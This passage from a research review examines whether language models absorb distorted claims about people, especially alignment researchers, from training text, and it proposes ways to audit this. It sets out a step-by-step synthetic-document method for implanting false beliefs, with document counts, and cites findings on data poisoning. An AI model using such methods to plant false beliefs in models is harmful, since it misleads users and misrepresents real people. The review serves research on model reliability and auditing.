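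In another version of the experiment, the reliable source was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one was wrong 95% of the time. The model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones. By analogy, a rare mistake about a researcher in a newspaper that is nearly always right could strongly influence a model, while an obscure forum's correction had little effect.

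In real text, which has no reliability labels, style can serve as a sign of reliability. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two biographies of each that disagreed on every detail. They worded each biography in five ways, using one style for the first version and another for the second. After fine-tuning LLaMA 2 7B on both versions, they checked which one it assigned a higher probability. A result of 50% would mean no preference.

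| Styles compared | How often the version in the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel version by about the same margin when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style. Three other models, two of them Chinese, also favoured newspapers over social media, by 57% to 77%. The preference for newspapers grew with model size.

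Li and colleagues think that models favour a style when texts in that style usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added up to nine unattributed biographies that agreed with the first group for every one that agreed with the second. The model then also favoured the first group's version for people who had no supporting biographies. With equal support, it favoured neither group. The same method could erase the preference for newspaper style over novels, or reverse it when most of the other biographies agreed with the novels.

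On this account, a model learns to treat a source as credible when that source usually agrees with the majority, so credibility partly depends on frequency. If an outlet is right about elections and football results, the model would also give more weight to its articles on Halvard. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that models have a related preference for government and newspaper sources among documents they read while answering. Repeating the claims of less credible sources could reverse this preference.

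Alignment researchers often explain their views informally, in forum posts and podcasts. If the preference for formal prose found in these experiments survives pretraining, models could favor a newspaper's version of a researcher's view over the researcher's own. To avoid this, they would need to learn that people are usually the best source on their own opinions. None of the experiments tested whether models learn this.

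### Implanting false facts in a large model

A larger experiment gives less reason to worry about credible sources. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wanted to know whether they could make a model hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. It worked as follows:

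1. They wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the false fact was true, with background details and consequences.
2. A language model proposed kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and then specific ideas for each kind. It wrote the documents, criticised them and revised them.
3. They mixed 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each false document began with a fixed marker. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations.
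4. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters on the mixture.

In most of the experiments, the researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then tested in three ways how deeply the model held each belief.

**Generality.** They checked whether the model used the fact when nobody asked about it directly. For example, they asked it to write software for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

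To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

Researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. They then checked how it classified the implanted claim.

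The synthetic documents usually produced beliefs that passed all three tests, except when the fact was absurd. The model often defended the false claim in debate and cited details from the invented documents. More time to reason did little to change this. One reasoning model trained on the cake claim acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. By contrast, models given the false fact only in their instructions used it in many tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Editing specific weights mostly failed to produce a belief that carried over to related questions.

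Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to test the effect of credibility. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed all names and affiliations. The model believed the false fact about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, which loosely fits Li and colleagues' findings about formal style, but it also made the documents more generic. Belief increased more clearly when the documents agreed more closely with the invented world and when they stated their claims more directly. Making them look more realistic mattered much less.

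This doesn't refute the earlier results, because the experiments tested different things. Li and colleagues included two competing versions in the same training. In Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning data, every document about the fact supported the false version, so there was no conflicting document for a credible name to outweigh. The forty thousand documents may also have been so persuasive that famous names added little. A reasonable guess is that credibility makes some difference when two accounts are about equally common, and little when one dominates.

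### The most plausible version

Slocum and colleagues chose facts that ranged from quite believable to ridiculous, and found that this made a large difference.

| Kind of false fact | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | The belief was robust, and even a stricter probe couldn't tell it from real knowledge |
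| Event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | The belief was usually robust, and three of five such facts escaped the stricter probe |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | The model mostly defended the claim, but the stricter probe could detect it |
| Absurd claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The model often used the claim but could reject it under scrutiny |

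The researchers designed the stricter probe to find any consistent difference between false and true facts, and ran it on a smaller model that they had trained on 20 of each at once. Telling the two apart doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false facts, because the probe might have picked up on some quirk of the generated documents.

They also tried to predict which facts the model would learn. Before any fine-tuning, they gave it multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. That probability explained around 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were less predictive.

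Plausibility isn't independent of frequency, since how plausible a claim is to a model depends on the text it has already learned. The inverse cube law contradicts every physics textbook in the training data, while the false story about Johnson contradicts only some sports news from 2022. The study can't separate a claim that seems unlikely in itself from one that many pages contradict.

The Johnson example is the closest to a claim about a researcher, because it concerns what a named person decided and contradicts accurate reports that the model had probably seen. Most distortions of alignment researchers' views are about as believable as that example. "Halvard wants America to pause" doesn't contradict any basic knowledge, and it fits the stereotype of a safety researcher. So a model might need fewer pages to learn this distortion than to learn a surprising truth, such as that a well-known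 safety researcher opposes any pause. This is again an inference, but it suggests that models will most often be wrong about people whose views differ from their reputation.

### How many pages it takes

Slocum and colleagues repeated their training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 synthetic documents. Belief in the false facts typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. More documents still helped with absurd facts and on the harder tests. For the more plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using a large set, if the total amount of training stayed the same.

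They also varied the diversity of the documents while keeping the number at 40,000. When every document paraphrased the same description, the model still repeated the false claim if asked about it directly, but it was much worse at applying the claim to indirect questions. Documents based on many different ideas produced a belief that affected the model's other reasoning. If the same is true of claims about researchers, a hundred rewrites of one news story might be enough to make a model repeat that Halvard wants America to pause. Varied essays, interviews and debates that all assumed the claim was true might also lead it to predict, wrongly, that she would support a particular American bill.

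The fine-tuning result doesn't show that a model must see 2,000 web pages to learn a distortion. Half the documents in the fine-tuning mixture promoted a single claim, but 5 million tokens would be one part in two million of a ten-trillion-token pretraining corpus. Each synthetic document was also entirely about its subject, while a news article may devote one sentence to a researcher's opinion. None of the 40,000 web pages was included to contradict the claim, whereas pages about a real researcher may include her own essay and other people's corrections.

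Fine-tuning also came last, so no later text could weaken the new belief, but in pretraining the model keeps learning from other pages after it has seen a distortion. These differences suggest that a false claim would need more documents in pretraining than in fine-tuning.

Other evidence suggests that a model could learn a false account more easily than Slocum and colleagues' experiments imply. They often had to overturn something the model already believed, while a model that has never encountered Halvard has no earlier view to displace. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could store a fact about an invented person after about 100 appearances. Dilution may also matter less than the proportions suggest. Krestnikov cites a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues in which the number of documents needed to poison a language model was nearly constant, regardless of how much training data there was. For a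 junior researcher with a few dozen mentions online, a handful of articles that made the same mistake could outnumber the accurate ones, even if there were far fewer of them than in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

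## Do models repeat common distortions about real people?

An audit of eleven models in June 2026 found that current models usually mention more than one account of who did something when several are in circulation, but are more likely to give only the dominant account if the question doesn't mention a rival. Although the audit is about inventors, it is the nearest published parallel to the case of alignment researchers. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the training text and then tested what a model learned from it. Auditors instead question finished models about real people, usually without access to the training text.

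### Who invented the radio?

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, collected 21 disputes over who invented or discovered something. For example, Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, while Russia honours Alexander Popov every year on a national Radio Day. For each dispute, they wrote an open question ("Who invented X?") and questions that named two claimants ("Who invented X, A or B?"), with the names in both orders. They translated the questions into twelve languages, which produced 1,380 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to five American models, five Chinese models and one European model, with no other instructions.

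Two language models then coded the 75,896 answers, and neither coded its own. They recorded which claimants each answer named and whether it acknowledged a dispute. The two coders agreed on 98.4% of the decisions about names, but Guey and colleagues have not yet checked the coding against human judgement.

| What the answer did | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Presented the credit as genuinely disputed | 60.5% |
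| Named a main claimant, but also a rival or some disagreement | 34.9% |
| Presented one claimant as settled fact | 4.6% |

The 4.6% understates what an ordinary user would encounter, because more than four-fifths of the prompts already named two claimants. The share of answers that presented one claimant as settled fact was 11.2% when the question was open and 3.1% when it named two. Part of this drop is automatic, since an answer such as "Marconi, not Popov" mentions a rival while rejecting him.

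The rate also varied between disputes. It was 23.6% for insulin, 16.2% for the liquid-fuel rocket, 0.8% for radio, and zero for calculus. The disputes with high rates typically had one dominant English-language claimant and less prominent rivals. In the insulin dispute, for example, Frederick Banting is far better known in English than his Romanian rival Nicolae Paulescu. Isaac Newton is a dominant English claimant to calculus too, but his quarrel with Leibniz is famous, so a model would have trouble learning about one man's claim without the other's.

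Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus presented a single name as settled in about 11–12% of answers, compared with 1–2% for the two lowest models. Some of that gap reflects answer length, because a short answer has less room to mention a rival name.

### The same question in another language

Guey and colleagues assigned each claimant the main language of the country that claims him and compared answers in that language with answers in the other eleven languages.

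| Claimant | Language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (airplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Philipp Reis (telephone) | German | 65% | 51% |
| Antonio Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers (airplane) | English | 99% | 98% |

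After adjusting for answer length, the claimant's prominence and other factors, they found that asking in the matching language raised the odds that an answer named a given claimant by about 80%. A claimant who would otherwise appear in half of the answers would appear in about 64%. For the open questions alone, the odds roughly tripled, which would raise that claimant's share to about 75%.

The models had evidently learned about both men in the radio dispute, and the language of the question affected which one they mentioned. One would expect this if a model's weights can support rival accounts at once. Guey and colleagues suggest the cause may simply be which names and inventions appear together in each language's text.

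They also tested whether the amount of text explains the effect, using the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language. Including article length barely changed the result. This is weak evidence against a role for frequency, because one encyclopedia article is a poor measure of how often news sites, schoolbooks and forums repeat a claim. A claimant's overall dominance in the historical record did help predict whether answers included him when the question named him.

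### How close inventors are to researchers

Disputes over inventions resemble distorted reports of a researcher's view. The question is about a named person, incompatible accounts exist online, some are much more common than others, and the models apparently answered from their weights. Suppose most pages report that Ines Halvard wants an American pause, and fewer report that she wants a joint one with China. By analogy, a model might give only the common version if asked "What does Halvard think about a pause?", and would be more likely to discuss both if asked "Does Halvard want an American pause or a joint one?"

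A study of quotations supports the same conclusion. Berman and colleagues found that models often failed to mention a quotation's author in more open-ended tasks, even when they could name the author if asked directly. A model's answer can therefore omit who holds a view even when the model can supply the name.

But the comparison with inventors is imperfect, because people don't agree on who invented the radio. Guey and colleagues measured which names the models mentioned, and don't treat an answer that names only Marconi as false. A question about Halvard's view does have a right answer, which is in her own essay. An answer that left out the joint pause would be wrong about her, and one that presented the two versions as equally credible would be only half right.

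The disputes in the audit are also well known. Historians have written for decades about whether Popov or Marconi invented radio, so training text describes the disagreement as well as each side's claim. Probably few pages explain that journalists have misreported a particular alignment researcher's views. A model might therefore present a distorted account of a researcher's views as settled fact more often than it does one side of a dispute over an invention, though nobody has measured this.

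The language effect may also apply to alignment researchers. Most writing about them is presumably in English, and much of the coverage in other languages may be based on English news reports rather than the researchers' own posts. If so, someone who asks about Paul Christiano in Portuguese would be more likely to get the headline version of his views than someone who asks in English.

### The same person in a different light

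An answer can get the facts about someone right and still give a slanted picture. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, studied this with 19 models and 3,991 politically relevant people, in the six official languages of the United Nations. They first gave a model a neutral request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a scale from very negative to very positive. They didn't ask for political opinions directly because models' answers depend heavily on how such questions are worded. They also checked that the descriptions broadly matched Wikipedia's, to make sure the model was describing the right person.

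The portraits varied with the maker of the model and the language. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese. The Chinese models' portraits were more favourable mainly for Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Prompts in Russian produced relatively favourable portraits of people critical of the West. American models also differed significantly from one another in how they portrayed people associated with progressive values.

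The same model wrote and rated each description, so some of the difference could come from the ratings. A Chinese model might rate a paragraph as hostile when an American model would rate it neutral. The study also can't separate the effects of web text from those of the developers' later training, although its title emphasizes the models' creators. Only the effects of web text would show that models learn distortions from the web. All 19 models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them.

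When models describe alignment researchers, slant is most likely to appear in the labels they use. A model could report Christiano's estimates correctly and still call him either a leading safety researcher or a doomer. Many alignment researchers also work for, or publicly criticise, the companies that build the models. Researchers could easily test whether Anthropic's Claude describes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, more warmly than a competitor's model does, but no one appears to have published such a comparison.

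### Popular falsehoods

Early large models often repeated popular misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that models learn from human text. The questions needed no specialist knowledge, yet the large models of the time were much less truthful than people. *TruthfulQA* concluded that bigger models were unlikely to solve the problem, since a model that imitates its training text more closely will also imitate its errors.

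Those models are now of mostly historical interest, and developers have since put much more effort into training models to answer accurately. The June 2026 audit suggests that current models do far better when a popular story has a well-known correction. Bell is the usual answer to who invented the telephone, but 98.3% of answers acknowledged a rival or a dispute. Meucci appeared in most answers in every group of languages. (Many of the questions had named a rival, which helped.)

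Misreported opinions seldom have corrections that famous. Websites that debunk popular myths have no reason to cover what Christiano meant by a number on a podcast. *TruthfulQA* also warned that a model could do well on its questions without being truthful in a specialised field. Progress on famous myths is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether models have stopped repeating obscure errors.

### How often models guess

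A false answer about a researcher can also be a guess, and current models differ enormously in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark of factual questions on business, law, health, science and other subjects. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as

rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

where each term is a number of answers. The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, and covers what it does with the rest. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November 2026, at its highest effort setting. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the benchmark, 4%, in October. Gemini 4 Carbon, its successor, was at 11%.

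If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% would have given about 24 false answers to the other 40, and one with a rate of 4% would have given one or two. A model can therefore answer many questions correctly and still guess often on the rest. Astra answered the second-largest share of these questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2.

The rate counts every wrong answer, including those the model learned from a false page, so it measures more than guessing. Argon therefore stated falsehoods it had learned about these subjects in at most 4% of the cases where it lacked a fully correct answer. This suggests that widespread learned errors are not inevitable, at least on questions with a clear answer in good sources. But a model cautious enough to withhold guesses may also withhold some false claims it has learned. An answer that leaves out a condition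 on a researcher's view might also count as partly correct, which would lower the rate even though the omission could seriously misrepresent the researcher.

### Why guesses can look like learned errors

A model's guesses are hardest to tell from learned errors when it guesses from a stereotype. Suppose a test covers 50 safety researchers, none of whom wants America to pause alone. The model has learned from the web that ten of them do. It has learned nothing about the other 40, but it guesses about them as often as the hallucination rates above suggest, and each time it assumes that a safety researcher must want America to pause alone.

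| Chance of guessing | False answers it learned | False answers it guessed | Share of false answers that it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 10 | about 24 | about 30% |
| 4% | 10 | 1 or 2 | about 86% |

The false answers all make the same claim, so an auditor who only read them could not tell learned errors from guesses. Treating every error as learned would exaggerate the effect of web distortions more than threefold for the first model, but would be nearly right for the second. A specific false claim is therefore better evidence of a learned distortion when it comes from a model that rarely guesses.

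The example is deliberately simple. Real models probably guess more on some kinds of question than others. They may guess more about someone's opinion than about a date, because a general impression of the person seems enough to answer a question about opinion. The stereotype presumably also comes from training text. A model that applies it has learned something false about safety researchers as a group, but not a false report about any one of them, so correcting the articles about Halvard would do little to fix it.

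Even a refusal may contain text that looks like an answer. *Remembering Unequally* (2025), an audit of what models recall about scholars' co-authors, includes replies in which DeepSeek R1 declined to name anyone and referred the user to academic databases. One of these replies also gave four made-up names as an example of the format. A person would probably recognize these as placeholders, but software extracting names from the reply could easily record them as the model's answer.

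### No direct test

No published study appears to have asked models what named alignment researchers believe and checked the answers against the researchers' own words. Cao and colleagues built a benchmark that is similar in form and covers the stances of American public figures, but they designed it to study how to change a model's answers.

Research on other thinkers has mostly tested biographical facts. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gave a model the names of 1,532 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850 and asked for six facts about each, including birthplace, citizenship, field of work and who had influenced them. The model was clearly most reliable on citizenship. Influence is the closest of the six to a question about a philosopher's ideas, but it is hard to grade. The study counted an answer as invented if neither of two public databases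 listed it, so a real influence that both had missed would count against the model.

These audits make it plausible that a model will sometimes give only the dominant account of a researcher's view, and that the wording and language of the question will affect which account it gives. They don't show how often models misstate alignment researchers' views, because none of them compared a model's account of someone's opinion with what that person had said.

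The study closest in subject, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), asked 241 models for their own estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment, rather than what they think researchers believe. It compared those estimates with a survey of 1,321 AI researchers. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, and extra reasoning barely changed the estimates. Almost every model rated loss of control as the most likely cause.

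A model's own estimate could still affect what it reports about other people. If it hasn't learned a researcher's p(doom), it might give its own estimate of around 10% instead. That is close to the figures Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton have given, so the model could appear to have learned their views when it hadn't. The same guess would be badly wrong for Roman Yampolskiy or Yann LeCun, whose estimates are at opposite extremes.

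## How could the effect be tested on alignment researchers?

A test needs a record of what the researchers believe, questions that show what a model has learned, and a way to trace the model's errors to its training text. Anyone with a chatbot could write the record and ask the questions. Examining a model's internals requires public weights, and tracing an error to its source also requires public training data. Methods exist, but they come from work on other topics, namely capital cities, cheeses and invented people.

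### The answer key

An answer key for 30 researchers, with ten questions about each, would have 300 entries. Each entry would record every part of the researcher's position and link to the primary source. One for Ines Halvard might read: "March 2023. Should governments pause the training of more powerful models? Yes, if the United States and China both sign up. About 60% sure that this would do more good than harm."

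The testers should pick researchers at random, for example from people who have recently published alignment papers, and not from a list of people who have complained of being misquoted. They should sample famous and obscure researchers separately.

Two people should write each entry separately, using only the primary source. If they disagree, or if the researcher's own words support two readings, as Paul Christiano's sometimes do, the entry gets the label "unclear or disputed" and doesn't count towards the error rate. The researchers can then check their own entries and will catch misreadings that outsiders miss. But a researcher asked in 2026 about a view from 2023 may describe their current view instead, so any correction should come with a dated quotation.

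Every date has to fall before the model's training data ends, and the questions have to mention it, because researchers change their minds.

The key should also list distortions, which the testers collect from news articles and forum posts before they question any model. For each distortion they add a decoy, a false statement that sounds about as plausible but that nobody seems to have published. If the distortion is that Halvard wants America to pause alone, the decoy might be that she wants America and Europe to pause together. A model that learned its errors from the web should choose the distortion more often than the decoy.

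### The questions

| Format | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "In March 2023, did Ines Halvard want governments to pause AI training, and on what conditions?" | Whether the model can state the position |
| Paraphrased | "What did Halvard think in early 2023 about halting work on more powerful models?" | Whether the answer depends on the wording |
| Negated | "Is it true that in March 2023 Halvard did not want America to pause alone?" | Whether the model tends to agree with whatever the question suggests |
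| Multiple choice | "Which did Halvard favour in March 2023: a joint pause with China, an American pause, a pause by America and Europe, or no pause?" | Whether errors match the distortion or the decoy |
| Indirect | "A bill in March 2023 would pause American training whatever China does. Would Halvard support it?" | Whether the model uses the position to work out something else |

Each question should start a new conversation, since the multiple-choice options would otherwise give away possible answers to the direct question. Web search should be off, and the order of the options should vary.

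Some entries in the test should be surprising truths, such as that a well-known safety researcher opposes any pause. If every researcher held the views people expect, a model could score well by guessing. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used surprising truths to separate what is true from what merely sounds true. It gave models examples of obviously true and false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising facts, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Models didn't steadily improve on this test during pretraining.

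Models may also judge whether an opinion is true when asked only whether someone holds it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* tested ten open models with users who said they believed, thought, supposed or were certain of something false. When asked whether the user held that belief, the models correctly said yes 48% of the time. An instruction not to fact-check raised this to 81%, while an instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37%. The problem may be smaller for questions about other people. *Belief in the Machine*, a summary of earlier tests, reports 80.7% accuracy on third-person beliefs and 54.4% on first-person ones. A test about a researcher's beliefs could easily include the instruction "Report her view, whether or not you agree with it".

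The testers should also ask the same questions about researchers who don't exist, giving each a plausible name and employer. If a model attributes the American pause to these people as often as to Halvard, it is probably applying a stereotype to her.

### Asking about the neighbouring facts

A model can give the same answer every time and still change it easily. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. One was which Brazilian served as vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on the wrong mathematician, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

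Xu and colleagues therefore propose also asking about related facts, which they call neighbours. Their *neighbourhood consistency* score is

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p₀ is the share of correct answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours. Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly, but gets three neighbours right 90%, 80% and 30% of the time. The product of those three is 0.216 and its cube root is 0.6, so the score is 0.6. A single neighbour that the model always gets wrong reduces the score to zero.

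They built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbours, and tested four models on the facts that each model had initially answered with perfect consistency. The table shows how much accuracy fell when the models saw one piece of misleading context from other agents, for the 35% of facts with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest.

| Model | Fall for high-scoring facts | Fall for low-scoring facts |
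|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Neighbours therefore add information that repeating a question can't, but even the high-scoring facts were far from secure. The gap didn't consistently shrink as Qwen2.5 models grew from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn reduced the damage in nearly every setting, while step-by-step reasoning sometimes made it worse.

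To test for a learned distortion, one can calculate the same score with the distortion marked as the right answer. The neighbours would be questions such as whether a Chinese refusal would have changed Halvard's mind, or whether she would have called a treaty essential. A high score would suggest that the model has learned more than a slogan about her, but it wouldn't rule out a stereotype, so the comparison with invented researchers is still necessary. Xu and colleagues used only facts that don't change over time, and questions about what a researcher believed on a particular date nearly meet that condition.

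*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats each answer as an imperfect measurement of a single underlying belief, and estimates that belief from many prompts. If one number can predict most of the answers, it makes sense to say the model has a belief. Asking directly for a probability worked relatively well, especially with highly capable models, so a tester could add the question "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that Halvard wanted America to pause alone?" The arguments that Slocum and colleagues used to challenge implanted facts would also work here.

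### Looking inside the model

A linear probe tries to read what a model treats as true from its internal numbers instead of its answers. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements and their negations, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Their simplest method worked as follows:

1. Run the model on each statement and record the list of numbers it has computed at the final full stop, in one middle layer.
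2. Average the lists for the true statements, and do the same for the false ones.
3. Subtract the false average from the true one. The result is a direction in the space of possible lists.
4. Score a new statement by how far its list lies along that direction.

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason, so Marks and Tegmark ran several checks on theirs. They tested probes on topics unrelated to their training data, and in the larger models, probes trained on statements comparing numbers by size were over 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary. They also trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely text. It did worse than chance on some negated statements, where the most likely ending is often false ("Paris is not in France"), so the truth probes must have picked up more than likelihood. Finally, they added a probe's truth direction to the model's internal numbers while it judged false statements.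 On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones, one probe's direction scored 0.85 in a model with 13 billion parameters.

Later work has found more limits to truth probes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe that was nearly perfect on plain statements misclassified almost all of their negations. Telling the model to judge correctness also changed the direction the probe found. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that some truth directions work across many subjects and others in only one, so a probe that works on geography may not work on people's opinions.

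To test whether a model attributes to Halvard the belief that a pause would help, the tester needs to give the truth probe the sentence "Halvard believes that a pause would help". If the sentence were just "A pause would help", even a perfect probe would show only whether the model treats that claim as true. With the longer sentence, the probe might still react to the claim inside it.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, show why this is a real risk. They gave a small model stories in which, for example, a barista fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk, sometimes without the barista seeing. They trained separate probes on the model's attention heads, the units that make up its attention, to identify what was in the jug and what the barista believed was in it. Probes on many heads could identify what was in the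 jug. On most heads, they did no better than chance at identifying the barista's belief, though they exceeded 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers. The stories supplied all the information the model needed, so the experiment doesn't show where a model stores opinions it learned in training.

Zhu and colleagues labelled every example twice, once for the character's belief and once for reality. A probe for researchers' views needs control sentences with the same two labels:

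| Control sentence | Is the attribution true? | Is the claim inside it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus believed that the Earth goes round the Sun | Yes | Yes |
| Ptolemy believed that the Sun goes round the Earth | Yes | No |
| Ptolemy believed that the Earth goes round the Sun | No | Yes |
| Copernicus believed that the Sun goes round the Earth | No | No |

A probe for attributions should score both "yes" sentences in the middle column high and both "no" sentences low. If it scores the two sentences in which the Earth goes round the Sun high, it has learned to detect true claims about astronomy rather than true attributions. The full set needs hundreds of such sentences about many people, with negated versions ("Ptolemy did not believe…"), invented names, and plausible false attributions. The probe should also work on people it wasn't trained on before anyone applies it to Halvard.

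Marks and Tegmark caution that they couldn't separate "true" from "commonly believed", and a popular distortion is commonly believed. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, standard probes also classed implanted falsehoods as true. A probe could therefore support the idea that a model has absorbed a distortion, but couldn't show where the distortion came from.

### Tracing an error to its source

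The simplest way to look for a cause is to search an open training corpus for every passage that mentions Halvard near "pause", label each as accurate or distorted, and check whether models make more errors about people with a higher share of distorted passages. *LMEnt* (2025) provides tools for finding mentions of a person or thing in pretraining data. It also found that models keep learning and forgetting facts throughout training, so it would help to record when the model saw each passage. A correlation alone wouldn't prove much, because fame might affect both the coverage and the errors.

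*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tracing tool for the open OLMo models, starts from the answer instead. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in 4.6 trillion tokens of training text, keeps those made of the rarest words, and shows up to ten matching documents for each, all in about 4.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the answer. The tool would miss an article that contained the same mistake about Halvard in different words, and it might turn up a correction that quoted the mistake.

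Influence functions are meant to get closer to the cause. They estimate how an answer would change if a given document had been missing from training:

influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ d

The term d describes how learning the document would change the weights, and g describes how the answer depends on the weights. H accounts for how changes to different weights interact. The influence is large when learning the document would make the answer much more likely. Calculating H exactly is impractical for large models, so researchers approximate it.

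The estimates are unreliable for facts. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked them by training small models with and without the text that supported particular facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. They used facts that a model learned only when the text was present, so they knew roughly where the right documents were. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and at most 26% did in models trained on Wikipedia. With one common method, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. For Halvard, the top results could be pages about her that never discuss a pause.

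Other studies are also discouraging. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found poor performance across several tasks. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) used a better method on a model with eight billion parameters, but ordinary text search still found more of the documents that stated a fact. The paper's explanation is partly that a document can influence an answer without stating it. In the same way, articles about safety campaigners in general could affect what a model says about Halvard.

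### Changing the training text

The most direct evidence comes from changing the text and training again. *DATE-LM* (2025) did this with planted errors, such as training examples in which caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. Retraining without the ten examples that attribution methods ranked highest for each subject reduced the false answer more than retraining without examples chosen by simpler methods. But the errors were in a known set of training examples, and nobody has such a set for Halvard.

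Removing the source of a belief completely is hard. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported facts in Wikipedia, accuracy on those facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed Persian sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and the model still got many of the facts right in Persian. A broader removal of 8.5% of the Persian text did lower accuracy. Removing a similar amount at random barely changed it, so the drop came from the loss of evidence rather than the smaller corpus. A test that deletes distorted articles about Halvard also needs a comparison in which a similar amount of text is removed at random.

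Testing a model on invented researchers avoids the problem of hidden sources, because the experimenters write all the training text about them. Each invented researcher gets a true position and a distorted version of it, and the experimenters vary the share of pages that carry the distorted version, perhaps 0%, 20%, 50% or 80%. They then train a second model from the same starting weights and on the same other text, but swap the shares between researchers. If a researcher's distorted share rises from 20% to 80% and the model's errors about that researcher rise with it, the change in share is the likely cause. Training several copies of each model would show how much answers vary by chance. To separate the effect of consistency from that of frequency, some researchers' false pages should all repeat the same distortion while others' should vary, with equal numbers of true and false pages, as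 in Krestnikov's experiments.

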